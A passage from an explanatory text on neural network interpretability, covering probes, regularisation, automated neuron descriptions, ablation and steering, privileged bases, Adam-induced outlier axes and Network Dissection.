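A probe could read a feature from the unused dimensions of the one-layer transformer, where the feature has no effect on the output. A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with what the network uses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. If an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, changing the activations may not change the refusal.

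The fitting procedure is another cause. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by linear regression. If one chooses axes along which the activations are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on each axis is

weight = c / (s² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the target and the activations along that axis, s² is the variance of those activations, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without regularisation (λ = 0), the weight is c/s². If the activations hardly vary along an axis, even a tiny covariance can then produce a very large weight, and some covariance arises by chance in any finite sample.

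For example, suppose the network uses an axis with variance 4 and covariance 1, and does not use another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The unregularised weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe's direction is within two degrees of the unused axis. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.24 and 0.01, which brings the direction within three degrees of the axis the network uses.

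Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes for birth year on 8,000 prompts about named people, all born in the 1900s, and tested each probe's direction with an interchange. They replaced the component of one person's activation vector along the direction with the component from another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. The average squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe's direction, the same as with no interchange. It fell to 7.1 with the best regularised probe's direction and to 6.4 with a direction trained to succeed at interchanges. The unregularised probe's direction was 85 degrees from the interchange-trained direction, and the regularised probe's was 26 degrees from it.

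Testing a probe on new data catches some of these failures. On names outside its training set, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the regularised probe's barely changed. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the unregularised probe was still more accurate on new sequences, even though interchanges along its direction had almost no effect. They recommend choosing the regularisation strength by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy. Their evidence comes from one language model and one toy model, and their derivation covers regression, whereas most probes in use are logistic.

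A related problem with logistic probes is that the features they rely on depend on the strength of regularisation, and training accuracy hardly helps to choose that strength. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a logistic probe for truth had a training accuracy between 0.98 and 1.00 at every strength tested. The paper therefore left this probe out of its main analysis.

### From a direction to a feature

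Given a direction, a researcher can sort inputs by their projection onto it and look for what the inputs with high projections have in common. The curve researchers sampled photographs from the whole range of activations, not just the top. Studying language models in 2024, the research group EleutherAI found that descriptions written from top examples alone were too narrow, and that descriptions written from samples of the whole range better identified which texts activate a feature.

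Top examples can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences with the highest values on single axes of the final layer of BERT, a language model. On axis 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Using only one of these collections would have led to a convincing but probably wrong account of the axis.

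To measure how common such patterns are, the team had two annotators look for them in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from single axes, 82 percent of the sets from random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, an axis had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The paper calls these axes neurons, but they belong to BERT's residual stream, where the architecture gives little reason to expect single axes to be meaningful.

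Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection of text occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that resemble each other, even if the direction as a whole represents nothing. They propose reading the top sentences from several collections. A pattern that recurs across them is better evidence that the direction represents a feature, though some features may occur in only one kind of text.

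Image researchers can also optimise an input, as with the curve neurons. For a direction that isn't a neuron, they adjust the pixels to raise the projection onto that direction instead of one neuron's value. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can be altered so that the resulting pictures show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that tells photographs from optimised images. One unit with this circuit still responded to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for it produced a picture of something else, such as a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

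Nobody had tampered with the network in which Cammarata's team found curves, so this attack does not undermine their pictures. The same paper's more relevant test, on ordinary networks, showed that optimised images activated largely different intermediate units than photographs of the same class did. An optimised image may therefore produce a high activation through combinations of units that photographs seldom activate. This is a good reason to treat the picture as a hypothesis and check it on photographs, as Cammarata's team did.

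### Descriptions written by language models

Reading examples by hand takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. First, GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Next, GPT-4 gets only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the real activations are first converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with negative values set to zero. The description's score is the correlation between predicted activations p and real activations a:

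r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

The sums run over tokens, and p̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses this rule.

Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the average score was 0.15. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, got much higher scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly by generating 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and keeping the highest-scoring one. For one neuron, candidates about technical terms and reliability scored below 0.1, while one about word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61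 and a human expert's averaged 0.55.

These averages depend on the model that makes the predictions. When Choi's team replaced the model they had trained for this task with an ordinary prompted model, the same automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The test passages also mostly had very high activations, so the scores provide little information about weaker responses. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) objects more generally that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

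*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for directions from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In the small model Pythia-160M, average correlation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text. The averages were fairly steady, but individual directions' scores varied with the sample. When the team drew a new random sample from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring directions overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a description while keeping the sample fixed made much less difference. A direction's score on one sample is therefore weak evidence about that direction.

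A description can also fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. Suppose a ten-token test passage contains "stop" twice, and the feature has the value 10 on the one after "don't" and 0 elsewhere. The broad description predicts 10 on both, so its correlation with the actual values is 0.67. If the passage contained only the "stop" after "don't", the correlation would be 1. Random text rarely contains the near misses that would show a description is too broad, and the top examples may all contain "don't", in which case they would not show that a description is too narrow.

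EleutherAI therefore tried other tests. In detection, a language model is given whole passages from every tenth of the activation range, mixed with passages that don't activate the feature, and classifies each by whether it fits the description. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain words marked and classifies each by whether the marked words fit the description. Detection was the most stable of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues compared, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tried. EleutherAI also had a model write new passages to fit each description, and for a significant fraction of descriptions, these passages did not activate the feature.

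Some directions are easier to describe by their effects on the output. EleutherAI found one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but that made "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. For this kind of direction, *ADAG* (2026) has a language model predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly a neuron promotes or suppresses each possible continuation of a prompt.

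### Ablation and steering

A causal test changes the activations and leaves the input alone. The two basic changes are ablation, which removes a direction's contribution, and steering, which adds to it. If v is a direction of length 1, ablation replaces the activation vector a with

a′ = a − (a·v)v

Ablating a direction sets the activation's projection onto it to zero, which for a neuron means setting its value to zero. If zero is an unusual value at that point in the network, setting the projection to its average is safer. Steering replaces the activation a with a + kd, where d is the direction and k sets the strength. If the direction matches the feature, ablation should make the network behave as if the feature were absent, and steering as if it were present.

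The difference between detecting and writing directions also affects ablation. In the French example, the formal French text is at (4, 2). Ablating the classifier's direction gives (3, 3), which is no longer French but is one and a half times as formal. Ablating the writing direction, (1, 0), gives (0, 2), which overshoots because the classifier's output is now −2, while it is 0 for other non-French texts. A clean edit measures French with the classifier's direction and subtracts that amount of the writing direction. The result is (2, 2), the vector for formal text that isn't French.

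Marks and Tegmark used steering to compare their candidate directions for truth. They gave the model statements about the meanings of Spanish words and, while it labelled each one true or false, added or subtracted a direction found on statements about cities. An effect of 0 means the labels did not change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it had for real truths, or the reverse. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the logistic probe's direction had effects of 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones. The difference-of-means direction had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two directions were about equally accurate as classifiers.

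Most of this advantage disappeared in the model with 70 billion parameters, where the effects were 0.55 and 0.99 for the logistic probe and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means. The difference of means is still a sensible default for steering, but the size of its advantage in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another.

A successful intervention doesn't prove what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also took a difference of means between passages with a likely last token and passages with an unlikely one, neither of which stated facts. In the smaller model, this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the labels for truth. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95. An experimenter who tested only those statements could have mistaken a probability direction for a truth direction. On statements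 where truth and probability conflict, probes trained on probability did worse than chance.

This makes it important to check that little else changes. If steering towards French also changes the topic or makes the output incoherent, the direction contains more than French. Adding random vectors of the same length gives a baseline for how much any change of that size disturbs the network. A large change can also produce an activation vector unlike any the network normally produces, which can set off computations it doesn't normally perform. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values from real inputs.

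Automatic descriptions of neurons have done poorly in causal tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons were active on all and only the text that their GPT-4 descriptions covered, and whether the neurons carried the described concept's influence on the output. Even the descriptions with the most confident scores had high error rates, and their neurons carried little or none of the concept's influence. Bills and colleagues had checked their scores against an ablation test and found them a reasonable substitute for it. Both findings can be true, because a score can rank descriptions sensibly even if the best ones are poor.

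### What correlation supports and what needs intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one step does not support claims on the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations here contain information about the feature | A probe predicts the feature on new inputs |
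| The neuron is active where its description applies | Predictions from the description correlate with activations on new text |
| Changing this direction changes the output on prompts like these | Interventions on such prompts |
| Without this direction, the model would have answered this prompt differently | An intervention on that prompt, with an account of what stays fixed |
| This is the only direction behind the behaviour | Tests that rule out the alternatives |

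The first two claims need only correlation. The fourth is hard to test even though an experimenter can run the same prompt again without the direction, because they must decide what to hold fixed while the later layers react to the change. Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to change an output without showing that the network needs it, since another part of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity, by adding the direction where it is absent and removing it where it is present.

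In a pilot study, researchers compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the experiments supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable results.

### The procedure

1. Name the feature, the place in the network, and the change in output that should follow if the network uses the feature there.
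2. Collect inputs with and without the feature that are otherwise as similar as possible. Include a second set in which the likeliest confusing property, such as probability in the case of truth, goes the other way.
3. Compute the difference of means and train a regularised probe on the same activation vectors. If the two directions are far apart, find out what else varies in the data.
4. Measure how well the candidate detects the feature in new inputs from a different source.
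5. Read examples from the whole range of projections, in more than one collection of inputs, and write a description. Score it on fresh samples that include near misses.
6. Ablate the direction where the feature is present and add it where the feature is absent, in amounts that occur naturally. Compare the results with those for random directions of the same length, and measure some behaviours that should stay the same.
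7. If the starting point is a direction with no known feature, begin at step 5, then use the description to collect inputs for steps 2 to 4. The difference of means should point roughly along the original direction. If it doesn't, revise the description before going on to step 6.

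## Why should neurons be special directions?

Methods for matching directions to features work on any direction, so they give no reason to start with single neurons. Any reason must come from the network, either from what its layers do to individual axes or from how training sets the weights.

### A change of axes that changes nothing

One can rotate the residual stream's axes without changing the network, and the same argument covers any activation vector a that the next layer only multiplies by a matrix of weights W. Pick any invertible matrix M and multiply the weights that produce a by M, so that the layer now produces Ma. Then replace W with WM⁻¹. The next layer computes

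WM⁻¹(Ma) = Wa

which is what it computed before, even though each number in the activation vector may now be a mixture of all the old ones. Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings. If the seventh number in every embedding happens to be high for animals, there is an equally good version of the network in which no single number tracks animals, and nothing in the architecture favours one version over the other.

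A function that acts on each number separately, such as a ReLU, breaks this symmetry. Take x = (1, −1) and let R be an anticlockwise turn of 45 degrees. Turning first and then applying the ReLU gives

ReLU(Rx) ≈ (1.41, 0)

while applying the ReLU first and then turning gives

R ReLU(x) = R(1, 0) ≈ (0.71, 0.71).

The next layer could cancel the rotation with R⁻¹ only if these two results were always equal. No other weights can recover the original output either, because rotating first can make the ReLU merge vectors that it would otherwise keep distinct. For example, (1, 2) and (0, 3) pass through a ReLU unchanged. Rotating them first gives about (−0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12), and the ReLU then maps both to (0, 2.12).

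Some changes still have no effect on the network's output. We can reorder the neurons if we reorder the next layer's weights to match. With a ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x). Neither change mixes one neuron with another, so the neurons' order and scale are arbitrary but their directions are not.

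### Which layers have a privileged basis

| Activation vector | What acts on each axis separately | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Channels of a convolutional layer, after the ReLU | The ReLU | Yes |
| MLP activations | A ReLU or similar function | Yes |
| MLP outputs | Nothing | Not expected |
| Word embeddings | Nothing | Not expected |
| Residual stream | Only small effects of the normalisation steps | Not expected |

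MLP outputs differ from MLP activations because the MLP's second matrix mixes the neurons. In the thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared how well several sets of directions in GPT-2 medium represented simple properties of tokens, such as being a plural noun or a past-tense verb. The MLP activations gave the best set of directions, as the symmetry argument suggests.

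### What could push features onto the axes

A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. A layer with a ReLU can still spread each feature over many neurons. Alignment is likely only if something makes it more efficient or more useful than other arrangements.

One candidate is the cost of keeping activations from going below zero. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, started from neuroscience, where firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Their first theorem concerns neurons whose values are weighted sums of some factors, plus a constant:

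zⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ

The factors eₖ are statistically independent, with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −r to r. The layer's energy is the average of the sum of its squared activations. Activations can't be negative, and the neurons' variances must add up to a fixed total C, which prevents the layer from reducing its energy by setting every activation to zero. Under these assumptions, energy is lowest exactly when each neuron depends on at most one factor.

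The proof rests on the constant bⱼ. Because the factors are independent, they sometimes push a neuron to its lowest value all at once, and bⱼ must be large enough to cover that case. With the smallest constants that work, the energy is

(1 + r²/σ²)C + r² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |wⱼₖ||wⱼₗ|

The first term is fixed. The second is zero only if no neuron has nonzero weights on two factors.

Suppose two factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each has variance 1/3. With one neuron per factor, each neuron needs a constant of 1, and the total energy is 2 × (1/3 + 1) ≈ 2.67. If we turn the neurons' directions by 45 degrees, each neuron has weights of size 0.71 on both factors. Its value can fall to −1.41 before we add the constant, so the constant must be 1.41, and the total energy rises to 2 × (1/3 + 2) ≈ 4.67. The variance is the same in both cases, so all the extra energy comes from the larger constants.

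This theorem doesn't require the layer to represent every factor, so a layer that represented only one could also reach the minimum. A second theorem adds the requirement that the layer reconstruct its input. The layer now receives a mixture of the factors instead of the factors themselves, and the mixing must keep their contributions at right angles and of equal size. The readout weights must have a fixed total size. Under these conditions, every arrangement with the least energy has at most one factor per neuron, as before, and every factor has at least one neuron.

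The second theorem, as first published, did not require the activations to be linear in the factors, and it is false without that assumption. Whittington and colleagues' correction gives a counterexample. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and use four neurons with the values ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Subtracting the second from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so the layer preserves both factors even though every neuron depends on both. If the factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear arrangement with readout weights of the same total size.

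This limitation is serious for ReLU layers because they can compute the counterexample. The energy there is 2/3 whatever angle u and v make with the factors, including the angle that gives each neuron one factor, so the penalty on activity doesn't favor the aligned version.

The case for alignment in nonlinear networks therefore rests on experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers and penalties on activity and weights. When the data were a linear mixture of the factors, neurons in every layer specialised in single factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only neurons in the later layers did. In their simpler linear networks, removing any one of the constraints produced neurons that mixed factors. Ordinary training often penalises weights but much less often penalises activations, so the training in these experiments favoured alignment more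 strongly than most training does.

### When mixing is cheaper

Independence is a strong assumption, and it turns out not to be the one that matters. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact conditions for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses or re-expresses its input and then rebuilds it. Their network must rebuild the factors perfectly, with non-negative activations and the least total cost of activity and weights. For two uncorrelated factors s₁ and s₂, centred on zero and with signs chosen so that the lowest value is no further from zero than the highest, each neuron takes a single factor if and only if

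(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The left side is the squared constant that a mixed neuron needs, and the right side is the sum of the squared constants that two separate neurons need.

Suppose both factors range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. If the factors are sometimes at −1 together, a mixed neuron needs a constant of 2. Its square is 4, while the squared constants of two separate neurons add up to 2, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the factors' sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared constant is only 1.44, and mixing is more efficient. The result therefore depends on whether the factors' extreme values occur in every combination, so that the data reach the corners of a rectangle.

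The condition is sharp enough that Dorrell and colleagues could switch a network from separate to mixed neurons by removing one data point. They also tested a nonlinear network that received an image with one lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data mixed the two factors in the hidden neurons. Removing the combinations along the diagonal was a larger change to the data but did not mix the factors.

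Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes more neurons than factors, and Whittington and colleagues' second theorem assumes at least as many. If a layer of a language model represents more features than it has neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, however large the penalty on activity.

### Moving the axes

If activation functions are what make the standard axes special, then applying the function along other axes should make those special instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tried this with tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply tanh to each number in the list. Bird chose a new set of directions bᵢ at right angles to one another, projected the activation vector x onto each, applied tanh to the projections, and added up the results:

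σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ)bᵢ

The experiments used small autoencoders that rebuilt handwritten digits or small photographs. To find out where the activation vectors pointed, Bird swept a cone through the plane between two chosen directions and measured the share of vectors inside it at each angle. In most tests with tanh applied along rotated axes, this share peaked at those axes after training, but there was no such pattern before training. In a comparison on one trained network, neither the standard axes nor random ones gave a clear signal.

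Bird removed other likely causes by using plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation or penalties. In the smaller networks, no activation function came before the layer under study, so the learned weights must have moved the vectors towards the new axes. Tanh gives both negative and positive values, so non-negativity can't be the only reason representations follow the axes.

The activation function determined which directions mattered, but the activation vectors did not always point along them. Bird also spread n + 1 directions evenly through a space with n dimensions and applied a version of tanh along them. In small networks, the vectors gathered away from the privileged directions, and in larger ones they gathered around them.

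Vectors that cluster around an axis also need not share a meaningful feature. Bird hand-picked a few neurons that seemed to represent one. The strongest candidate had one sign for ships and aeroplanes and the opposite sign for frogs and horses, perhaps because it responded to sky and water. Other neurons showed no such differences between classes.

### Whether separate networks reach the same axes

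In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested the symmetry argument on a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92 percent accuracy. They applied a random rotation just before a layer's activation function, froze the rotated layer, and retrained everything after it, then repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. If the axes were arbitrary, the later layers should have recovered the lost accuracy.

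The axes therefore matter, but they needn't be the same in every network. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, matched their neurons as well as possible, and measured how closely the matched neurons agreed. Agreement was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. Agreement rose significantly when the researchers copied just two early blocks from the first network into the second and froze them, so a network's axes seem to depend partly on what its early layers happen to compute.

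*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives a more favourable result using a different baseline, in which the axes are gradually rotated. Across networks with different starting weights, architectures and training photographs, the original axes agree better than the rotated ones. The two results can both be true, because neurons can beat this baseline and still be far from identical. This is also consistent with researchers finding curve neurons in several networks even though most neurons have no exact counterpart elsewhere.

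### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that a few axes of the residual stream in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than those on any other axis, although by the symmetry argument the axes should all look alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 axes, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them had extreme values. A large feature with a random direction would contribute only about 1/36 of its size to each axis, so we wouldn't expect a few axes to stand out.

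They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the numbers x in one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

If feature directions are random, the numbers in an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. By comparison, a list of 1,000 numbers in which one is huge has a kurtosis near 1,000. The kurtosis of the model's activation vectors was far above 3, but randomly rotating the axes brought it down to almost exactly 3.

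They first suspected layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before other parts of the network read it and treats the axes slightly differently. They replaced it with a version that gives the same result whichever perpendicular axes are used. The model performed just as well, but the extreme values remained.

The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features on separate axes. But rotating the whole trained model hardly changed its loss, its error in predicting text. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and every layer that read from it or wrote to it. This model learned as well as one without the rotation. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared along the axes used inside the layers, which are the axes the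 computer uses to store the weights.

### Adam as the cause

That left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, which most transformers are trained with, keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

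−η m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the step size and ε is a small constant. Because each weight has its own v, the step depends on the choice of axes. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, SGD moves the first weight three times as far, while Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount. If we now rotate the axes so that the gradient is (3.16, 0), Adam moves only along the first new axis, which is a different step in the original space. SGD takes the same step either way.

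Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam by elimination but did not claim to have proved it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained the SGD model until it reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference can't be due to a worse model.

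In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for a related optimiser called RMSProp, and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model was worse at predicting text, so that comparison is less convincing by itself. But they also built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its averages and then rotates the resulting step back. Combined with a change to the attention mechanism that had not removed the outliers on its own, the variant reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. This is probably the best evidence that Adam contributes to the outliers, since the variant is still adaptive and only changes the axes along which it adapts.

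Raising Adam's constant ε is another test, because it makes differences in v matter less and Adam behave more like SGD. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a larger ε reduced the outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters. There is now strong evidence that Adam is the main cause, but it is less clear how its separate step sizes lead to very large activations along a few axes.

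### Whether these axes carry features

An axis can have unusually large values without corresponding to a feature. Kaul and colleagues note that the same axes have extreme values for every input, and suspect that these axes represent nothing about the input. *S2D* (2026) treats the dominant directions in the weights as meaningful, but their extreme sizes as a side effect of training.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for meaning along the residual stream's axes in 12 language models. They matched each axis of one model to the best-correlated axis of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. To keep outliers from inflating the results, they left out tokens with extremely large activation vectors. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random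 rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. Single axes also tracked grammatical properties and people's ratings of words slightly better than rotated axes did, in most models.

In every model, however, the best rotation the researchers could find did much better than the original axes. They describe the axes as "partially canonical", which seems fair as long as readers remember that the axes' advantage is small. That advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training. They suggest that Adam may let a residual axis take most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so respond to the same things as those neurons, but they did not compare models trained with different optimisers.

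*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that the original axes of the residual stream are already good enough for reading features. Nalagatla passed each token in a model's vocabulary through the model as a one-token input and kept only the sign of each number in the residual stream. For a category such as animals, the method takes 50 example tokens, finds the axes whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary, and scores any other token by how many of those signs it shares.

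Across 175 categories and four language models, the average score for this method was between 0.975 and 0.993, where 1 means every member of a category outranks every token outside it and 0.5 is chance. The best single axis for a category averaged only 0.77 to 0.84. A trained linear probe scored 0.9997, against 0.9814 for sign counting. Nalagatla considers this gain small, but in a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, the number of unrelated tokens ranked above an average member would fall from about 4,600 to about 75.

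High scores from counting signs also don't show that the axes are special. If a category shifted activation vectors in a direction unrelated to the axes, the shift would still slightly change the odds of a positive sign on many axes, and counting hundreds of signs would add up these small differences. The same would be true after a random rotation. In one of the models, features that the method found without labels used about 900 of the 2,560 axes on average, which is closer to a direction spread over many axes than to a feature with its own axis. Nalagatla also found that flipping a category's signs while the model was running suppressed the concept, while flipping signs on other axes did not. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern as a whole, but it could do so without any one of those hundreds of axes standing for the feature.

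## How often do neurons match features, and do random directions do as well?

A privileged basis makes it possible for neurons to match features, but we have to measure how often they do. In one of the first attempts, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that random directions in the later layers of image networks looked as meaningful as single neurons. If that were right, a neuron would deserve no more attention than any other direction, even if the images that activate it most strongly share a clear subject.

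### Looking only at the top images

Szegedy's team chose a direction and searched images that the network had not seen in training for those whose activation vectors had the largest projections onto it. When the direction lies along an axis, these are the images that most excite one neuron. The team tested single neurons and random directions, first in a network that reads handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. In both cases, the top images for a given neuron or direction had something in common. For example, the top digits for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole rather than to individual neurons.

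The paper shows rows of images without scoring them, and it includes only the images with the largest projections onto each direction. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis doesn't explain how a layer behaves on other inputs. A direction that mixes two features can look as if it matches only one when we see only its top images. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.8 on a neuron for dogs and 0.6 on a neuron for wheels, and each neuron has the value 10 when its subject is present and 0 otherwise. If no image contains both, images of dogs have a projection of 8 and images of wheels have a projection of 6. The top images are then all dogs, and the wheels appear only further down the ranking.

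In a blind test, Bolukbasi and colleagues found no advantage for the axes of BERT's residual stream over random directions, but this test, too, used only top examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the test covered 25 axes and 33 random directions and reported no confidence intervals, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the axes.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judging neurons by eye with a score over a whole dataset. The dataset, Broden, labels 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers. The method scores each neuron as follows.

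1. Run the network on every image and record the neuron's value at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 0.5 percent of all positions.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the image and mark the region M where it is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L by intersection over union, adding up the areas across images:

   IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

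5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04.

The result for a layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. But the fixed threshold also limits scores, because it restricts each neuron's region to 0.5 percent of all pixels. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, and if a colour covers 5 percent of all pixels, a neuron that fires only on that colour can score at most about 0.1. A colour that covered more than 12.5 percent could not have a detector. Bau's team found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the detector counts.

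### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau's team used this score to test the claim about random directions. They took conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix, so each of the 256 new axes was a mixture of the old ones. The team found 80 percent fewer distinct detectors along the new axes. They also tried smaller rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

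The rotation destroyed no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and produce exactly the same output. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the last three layers of an AlexNet from scratch on rotated vectors and got 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent after retraining on the original vectors. Brown and colleagues later found that rotation seriously damaged a network, but they rotated before an activation function, whereas Zhou and colleagues rotated after one, where the next step was only a matrix multiplication.

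The longer paper also reports ten full rotations of each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. One of its examples helps to explain the earlier result. Under one random rotation, the top images for the best head direction looked highly consistent, so the direction would have passed Szegedy's test. But when Zhou and colleagues scored it on the whole dataset, it matched heads less well than the best single neuron did.

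In this layer, neurons clearly match labelled concepts better than random axes do. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the total counts distinct concepts, so ten rotated axes that all detected sky would add only one. The result also doesn't show that neurons are the best axes available, since it compares them only with random ones.

### Can a learned rotation do better?

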